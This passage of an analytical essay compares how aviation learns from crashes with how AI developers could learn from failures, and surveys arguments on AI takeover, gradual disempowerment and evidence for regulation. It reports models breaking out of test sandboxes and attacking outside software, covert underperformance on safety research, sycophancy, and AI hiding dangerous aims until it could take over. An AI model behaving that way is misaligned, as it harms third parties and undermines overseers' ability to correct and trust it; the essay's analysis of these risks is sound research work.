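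Unlike the Comet's engineers after Elba, the FAA and Boeing knew much of the cause, but they chose a temporary fix that depended on pilots reacting correctly under pressure. People can underestimate how soon a crash will happen again even when it is visible and they largely understand its mechanism. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) gives a reason to expect a repeat when a crash comes from a mistaken engineering belief. Every aircraft of the type is built on that belief, so another can crash without any new flaw in the design.

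The MAX also shows that design stability can give false comfort. The 737's long record was good evidence about its unchanged parts but almost none about MCAS. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules, but Downer argues that no rule can define exactly what counts as a "light modification", so safety depends on the judgement of the people who decide. He regards the MAX crashes as avoidable, unlike accidents whose causes tests could not have revealed. *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy* (2020) attributes the crashes to small changes that became dangerous in combination.

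### From one AI model to the next

Frontier AI models accumulate experience far faster than airliners. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had just one conversation a week, they would reach a billion conversations in about eight days. Developers can therefore learn very quickly about failures that are easy to notice. But AI lacks stable designs. A company may replace a model within months, and the new one can behave quite differently, even though it usually shares training methods and much of its data with the old one.

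Boeing's engineers at least knew that they had added MCAS. An AI developer can list what it changed in training, but it can't tell from that list how the model's behaviour will change, so it has to test the new model.

Sometimes the results are encouraging. Anthropic tested models in an environment it had deliberately made less secure, and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A fall this large would be very unlikely to be chance, even if the test had only a few dozen scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5, released between the two, scored 3.3 per cent, so most of the improvement probably came before Mythos 5.2.

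The comparison doesn't show which change in training was responsible, and some of the drop could be due to the newer model being more suspicious that it was in a test. Still, on its face this is how learning from failure should work, since Anthropic knew about a failure, measured it in the next models, and found much less of it.

Other failures appear for the first time in a new model. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on some safety research, a problem essentially absent from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Like MCAS, the problem was new, so even years of experience with the predecessor would not have revealed it.

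A developer therefore can't assume that one model's clean record applies to the next. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had completed many tasks of some kind without a failure, that record would be evidence about GPT-6 Astra only to the extent that someone could show that the two models behave alike on such tasks. An aircraft engineer can compare two wings part by part, but nobody has a good way to measure in general how similarly two models behave.

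### Fixing every copy at once

AI has some advantages over the airliners Downer discusses, most obviously that it can be fixed faster. Airlines had six years to install the 737's new rudder system, whereas OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in about a day. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once.

Comet airliners built to the same design could have very different fatigue lives, so a test on one could only suggest how long another would last. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a finding about one applies to all of them, although the same model may still give different answers to the same question.

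Above all, developers can turn old failures into tests and run them on each new model, as programmers have long done with ordinary software in regression testing. AISI and Anthropic did something similar when they replayed the Mythos 5 incidents with other models. If every serious incident became a test, companies could share a growing collection of them. Lessons would then carry over even as models change, and AI developers could learn from failure as well as aviation does without needing designs as stable as the airliner's.

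I think this reply succeeds for failures that have already happened. It is much weaker for new ones, since a collection of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have contained nothing about weaker safety research. The tests can also become unreliable if a developer trains a model on the scenarios it later uses for testing, because the model may do well on those scenarios and badly on slightly different ones. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training and varying the details.

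Fast updates spread mistakes as quickly as fixes. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users within days. By contrast, the MAX had been carrying passengers for 17 months before its first crash and still made up a small part of the world's fleet. A company can limit the damage by giving a new model to a few users first, although a small trial did not reveal the problem with GPT-4o.

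A company also can't always replace the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run them. If such a model has a serious flaw, the developer can release a better version but can't stop people from running the old one.

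## Acting before a catastrophe

An AI company can turn a failure into a test for its next model only if people can still try again afterward. Some writers think the worst AI failure would leave people unable to do so. If they are right, even a perfect version of aviation's process for learning from crashes would start too late.

### Having only one attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. People learned to handle car crashes and epidemics by trial and error, because these happened often and most people survived them. Nobody could learn from an existential disaster that way, so Bostrom concludes that people must foresee such dangers and pay to prevent them before one has happened.

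People can sometimes act before a catastrophe. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they did calculations, which showed that it wouldn't. They could rely on the answer because they already understood the physics well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Their argument goes roughly like this:

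1. Companies will eventually build AI that could kill or permanently overpower humanity if it tried.
2. If it tried, nobody would get to correct the mistake and start again.
3. Until then, developers can learn only from AI that could not succeed.
4. Methods that work on the weaker AI may well fail on the stronger kind.

They conclude that nobody should build such an AI with anything like today's understanding.

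Having to succeed the first time is not in itself alarming. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned, but bottled water almost never is. NASA also landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in conditions similar enough to learn from. Alarm about AI therefore requires a reason to think that its developers can't practise in the same way.

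Carlsmith also hopes to prevent the situation in the first premise. If no single AI can defeat everyone else, humanity's survival won't depend on any one system's motives. But people may come to need some AI systems to hold others in check, and those systems might be able to overpower humanity together. Even if people kept them from coordinating, several might seize power separately at about the same time, for example during a war. People would have a better chance of coping with two escaped AI agents if the escapes came six months apart rather than a few days.

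In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky replies that people also get only one try at any such scheme. He gives the example of Viking 1, a NASA probe that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers had sensibly designed it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent one to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could then receive no more updates, including one to undo the mistake.

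### Do small failures resemble the large one?

Yudkowsky also uses space probes to argue that practice may not be enough. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, knew the relevant physics, and understood valves far better than AI developers understand their models, but no test on Earth had reproduced those 11 months.

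Viking is also evidence that engineers can get hard things right the first time. Both landers reached the surface safely in NASA's first attempts to land on Mars, and Viking 1 then worked for six years. Yudkowsky accepts that this can happen, but thinks it does only when engineers start with a well-understood design.

Unlike a valve, an AI might also behave well because it wanted power and reasoned well enough not to try to take over while people could still stop it. Yudkowsky compares testing an AI at that stage to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The 3/*n* rule for clean test runs doesn't help here because it covers only situations like the ones tested, so a million clean runs by an AI that could not take over don't limit the failure rate of one that could.

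Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, disagrees in *A Non-Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He expects a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and trusted with slightly more. For a takeover to come without warning, a model would have to hide its aims perfectly when it did nothing else perfectly, and care enough about later models to wait for them to act. Barak thinks larger and larger failures are much more likely to come first. People might still ignore them, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

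Much of this disagreement is about *r*, the chance that an AI with dangerous aims would give itself away before it could succeed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a series of models has dangerous aims, and then sees no sign of them. If *r* is 90 per cent, their estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. If *r* is 10 per cent, it should fall only to about 47 per cent.

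The incidents of 2026 suggest that reckless AI often does reveal itself. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project while writing out its reasoning, and AISI's security staff noticed within the same month. But Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to finish a task, not waiting for a better opportunity, so the incident is weaker evidence about an AI that would wait. The value of *r* may also be falling. Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested, and developers who train away the misbehaviour they can see may leave hidden misbehaviour in place.

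So far, the evidence fits Barak's view better, since failures have appeared early and in public. But this doesn't show that the fixes will keep working on an AI that could defeat humanity. A review in Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

### The case for trial and error

Four days after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter defending the right to make mistakes. Wildavsky (1979), in *Trial Without Error*, objects to any rule that forbids people from trying something new until they can guarantee it won't go wrong. Nobody could give that guarantee, because the things that might go wrong are endless. He thought the steam engine would have failed such a test.

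Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) presents a choice between anticipation, or preventing dangers in advance, and resilience, or the ability to recover from them. According to Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky prefers anticipation only when people can predict the danger and know what to do about it. Otherwise they are likely to guard against the wrong thing and use up resources they will need when something else happens.

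Precaution can also hurt people. Wildavsky argued that if regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that nobody knows much about, according to Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political thought. Similarly, if regulators had demanded proof that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers before allowing any on public roads, Waymo could never have collected the evidence. If Waymo's injury figures are right, the delay would have led to more injuries. The victims of such a delay can be as hard to notice as those of a subtly bad chatbot, because none of them would know that a Waymo might have spared them.

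Trial and error has worked surprisingly well even for some diffuse and delayed harms. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) traces a century of American experience with pesticides. Beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that sprays were killing their bees, and by the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to wait until their trees had finished blossoming. Problems that nobody could see took longer to recognize, and persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. Still, by the 1980s the average American consumer probably had less to fear from pesticides than in the 1960s.

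Morone and Woodhouse think trial and error works badly when a mistake affects huge areas, can't be undone, takes years to show, or is one of too many possible mistakes to watch for. Regulators did better when they also tested chemicals in advance and limited the damage from the worst cases. They were also lucky, because nature turned out to be more resilient than anyone had reason to expect.

Wildavsky's theory doesn't work well for irreversible failures. He argues that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks, fail and adapt. This works for a market, where companies can learn from another's bankruptcy, but not when the failure of one part destroys the whole system. People can neither predict what a superintelligence would do nor say with confidence how to control it, so under Wildavsky's rule they should rely on resilience in exactly the case where Bostrom thinks nobody could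 recover. Wildavsky partly allowed for this in his letter, where he said he would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils.

Short also objects that governments found many hazards by monitoring public health, which requires more anticipation than Wildavsky seems to want. Short's other objection is that the people who suffer from an experiment are often not the ones who benefit from it, which a sum of total costs and benefits leaves out.

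### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, while organisations work out how to use it. They want governments to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks and to treat reducing uncertainty as an important goal in itself. Better software security, for instance, helps against attacks by either criminals or AI. They think drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make things worse, partly because limiting advanced AI to a few companies would leave everyone dependent on those companies.

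One answer to the concern about irreversible failures is that an AI can be very capable without being powerful. A hospital or bank would have to give it power, and would first want to see it do well at less important work. An AI that misread instructions dangerously would fail at that work, long before anyone let it run anything essential.

The 2026 incidents count partly against this. Claude models got access to strangers' computers by accident, not because anyone decided they had earned it. When Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to release, it put usability ahead of practice at accepting limits. Companies under pressure don't always wait for a good record before they give AI systems power. On the other hand, the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to trick refused its code, which is the sort of ordinary defence that Narayanan and Kapoor want to strengthen.

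*AI is not normal technology* raises another objection. It accepts that the policies proposed by people who see AI as a normal technology may be right, but disputes their inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts will be gradual. The objection has some force, because a technology can spread slowly and still, unlike electricity, have goals of its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some precaution. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they argue that restricting something because of harm that hasn't happened needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive measure would also work. Yudkowsky and Soares would say they have that justification. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether a less restrictive measure could work against an AI that could overpower everyone.

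### A catastrophe without a crash

An irreversible failure can be slow. Bostrom uses the term "whimpers" for a category of existential risk in which a civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses what people value.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI might gradually reduce people's influence over governments and companies. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI does more of the work, these institutions will need people less and may pay less attention to what they want. Something similar can happen in countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers depend less on taxing their citizens. People could still vote, but wealth from an AI-run economy might influence politicians more than voters did. By the time most people objected, they might have little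 power left to change course.

This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. Each step could be a reasonable decision, such as a company's choice to automate its accounts department, so an investigator who examined any one step would find nothing wrong.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an AI takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms slowly weaken society. Manipulation might erode trust while cyberattacks and job losses strained institutions. A shock that a healthy society would have survived could then cause a collapse. The collapse would resemble a crash, but investigators might blame the shock and overlook the years of damage that had left society vulnerable to it.

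Both accounts are open to good objections. A slow process gives people time to respond, and sometimes they have, as when workers in the nineteenth century won shorter hours and the vote during an upheaval that at first weakened many of them. People who own shares or receive pensions could also benefit from an automated economy without working in it. And if AI systems do what their users want, citizens could use them to organise and to watch their governments.

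Kulveit and colleagues can reply that workers won those rights partly because they could strike, and that strikes achieve little if AI can do the strikers' work. This is the strongest part of their argument, though it depends on AI replacing nearly all workers rather than changing the work most of them do.

A harder problem is how to test the account of gradual disempowerment. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs could be an early sign of it, or they could be the result of high interest rates and overhiring. Researchers would have to predict specific changes, such as a steady fall in workers' share of national income, and say when they expect to see them.

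### How much evidence is enough?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first.

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if it will arrive in time to help. Germany took four years to withdraw thalidomide, but the epidemic of birth defects ended once the drug was off the market. Evidence of an AI takeover or of lost political power might arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

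Even when a possible catastrophe is enormous, people need evidence about which danger is likelier and whether a precaution would work. If a precaution means a loss of *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the chance of the catastrophe is greater than *C*/*L*. Human extinction makes *L* so large that a one-in-a-billion chance could justify almost anything. The same reasoning could justify either banning AI or hurrying to build an AI that might stop the next pandemic.

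Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to produce the missing evidence, through measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

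The comparison with tobacco shows why companies should not control the evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular AI risk is real. An industry can ask for more evidence out of self-interest and still be right that there isn't enough. Like Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty. The two groups could agree on what to measure but disagree about what to do if the results stay ambiguous.

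### Warning shots

Many people hope that AI will provide a warning shot, meaning a visible but survivable failure that prompts action before a much worse one. Thalidomide was a warning shot for the United States. The FDA had never approved the drug, and only about 17 American children were born with injuries from it, but the disaster abroad led Congress to pass a much stricter drug law in 1962.

Warning shots don't always change what people do or believe. The 737 MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash. *In the shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) argues that the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima failed to overturn experts' claim that nuclear power was safe.

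The agent incidents of 2026 are a direct test of the hope. Anthropic and AISI disclosed their first cases in late July and August, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach in September. Only measures taken after those disclosures can be responses to them, and the link is much clearer if the people who took the measures cited the incidents.

| Measure | Date in 2026, unless stated | Did the disclosures prompt it? |
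|---|---|---|
| METR gets access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff | After July | Yes |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in all its internal evaluations | October | Yes |
| European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents | November | Yes |
| Australia plans tighter control of AI | By November | Yes, after the Medicare breach |
| US and China set up a channel for AI incidents | September | Unclear |
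| Paris Call promises shared alerts about serious incidents | November | Unclear |
| US government seeks early access to new models, and forces Anthropic to withdraw two | June | No |
| California and New York pass frontier AI laws | 2025 | No |
| EU postpones its main rules on high-risk AI | July | No |

The American measures in June came before the disclosures, so they were not responses to them. An executive order called for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's account of the new licensing system. The European postponement took effect on 27 July, the day before AISI's staff noticed data leaving their network.

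Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, which was timely and deals with incidents. But The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Axios reported that the US–China channel came out of a summit amid wider tension over AI, so the incidents may have done little to bring it about.

The clearest responses came quickly, from the organisations that had caused the incidents. Anthropic went further than closing the particular gap by searching hundreds of millions of transcripts and experimenting with how it trains its models. Governments mainly asked questions and made plans. None of the measures that clearly followed the disclosures had yet legally required a company to build or release AI differently.

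This may be a reasonable reaction to incidents that did little damage, and it doesn't show that governments would also respond weakly to a disaster. But a warning shot has to prompt action while the damage is still small, and aviation's history is not encouraging. The crash of TWA Flight 514 in 1974 led to a national reporting system, which the United crew's near miss six weeks earlier had not.

### Making failures easier to see

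Governments could do several things without first deciding whether Yudkowsky or Narayanan is right. Each would repair a different part of the learning loop.

| Measure | What it would make easier | Harms it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Required logs | Tracing a failure to its causes | Harms that appear after the logs are gone, or that leave no trace in them |
| Protected reporting | Recognising failures and near misses | Harms that nobody involved notices |
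| Independent investigators | Finding causes that someone can change | Harms with no particular event to investigate |
| Population surveys | Measuring diffuse harm and exposure | Rare harms, and usually the cause |

Logs would help most with AI agents, if companies also had to search them and report what they found. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of one incident may be split between the model's developer, a cloud provider and the company whose app uses the model, so none of them sees the whole incident. Keeping logs for a long time also puts users' privacy at risk, because people can sometimes be identified even after a company removes their names. And a developer has no logs from a model that people run on their own computers.

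Protected reporting would reveal problems that automatic monitors aren't designed to detect. For example, an engineer who sees a colleague dismiss a worrying test result could tell an outside body without losing their job. Pilots' reports work partly because a pilot usually knows when a flight has nearly gone wrong, but a teacher whose pupils are slowly learning less because of AI may not know there is anything to report.

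If independent investigators had a legal right to the evidence, organisations such as AISI and Anthropic would no longer lead the inquiries into their own failures. The investigators could also study a group of similar complaints, as doctors did with thalidomide. They could do much less about losses in the job market, which no single decision explains.

Surveys are the only one of these measures designed for harms that nobody reports. Every year, researchers could ask a random sample of people, including some who don't use AI, whether and how they use it, whether they have found work and how well they are sleeping. They would need about 15,000 people in each year's sample to detect a rise from 10 to 11 per cent in a common problem. A government could afford a survey of that size, but it would be too small to be useful for something as rare as suicide.

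A survey also can't easily show that AI caused a change. A randomised trial, like the one that exposed Vioxx, would do better, and AI companies could run one when they introduce a new safeguard. If a company first gave the safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users, an outside researcher could compare the two halves to see whether it helped, at least with problems that are common and appear quickly.

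None of this would give humanity a second attempt after a takeover. Logs and protected reporting might still make a takeover less likely by raising *r*, the chance that an AI with dangerous aims gives itself away early. How much they raise it depends on whether such an AI leaves any trace while it waits to act.
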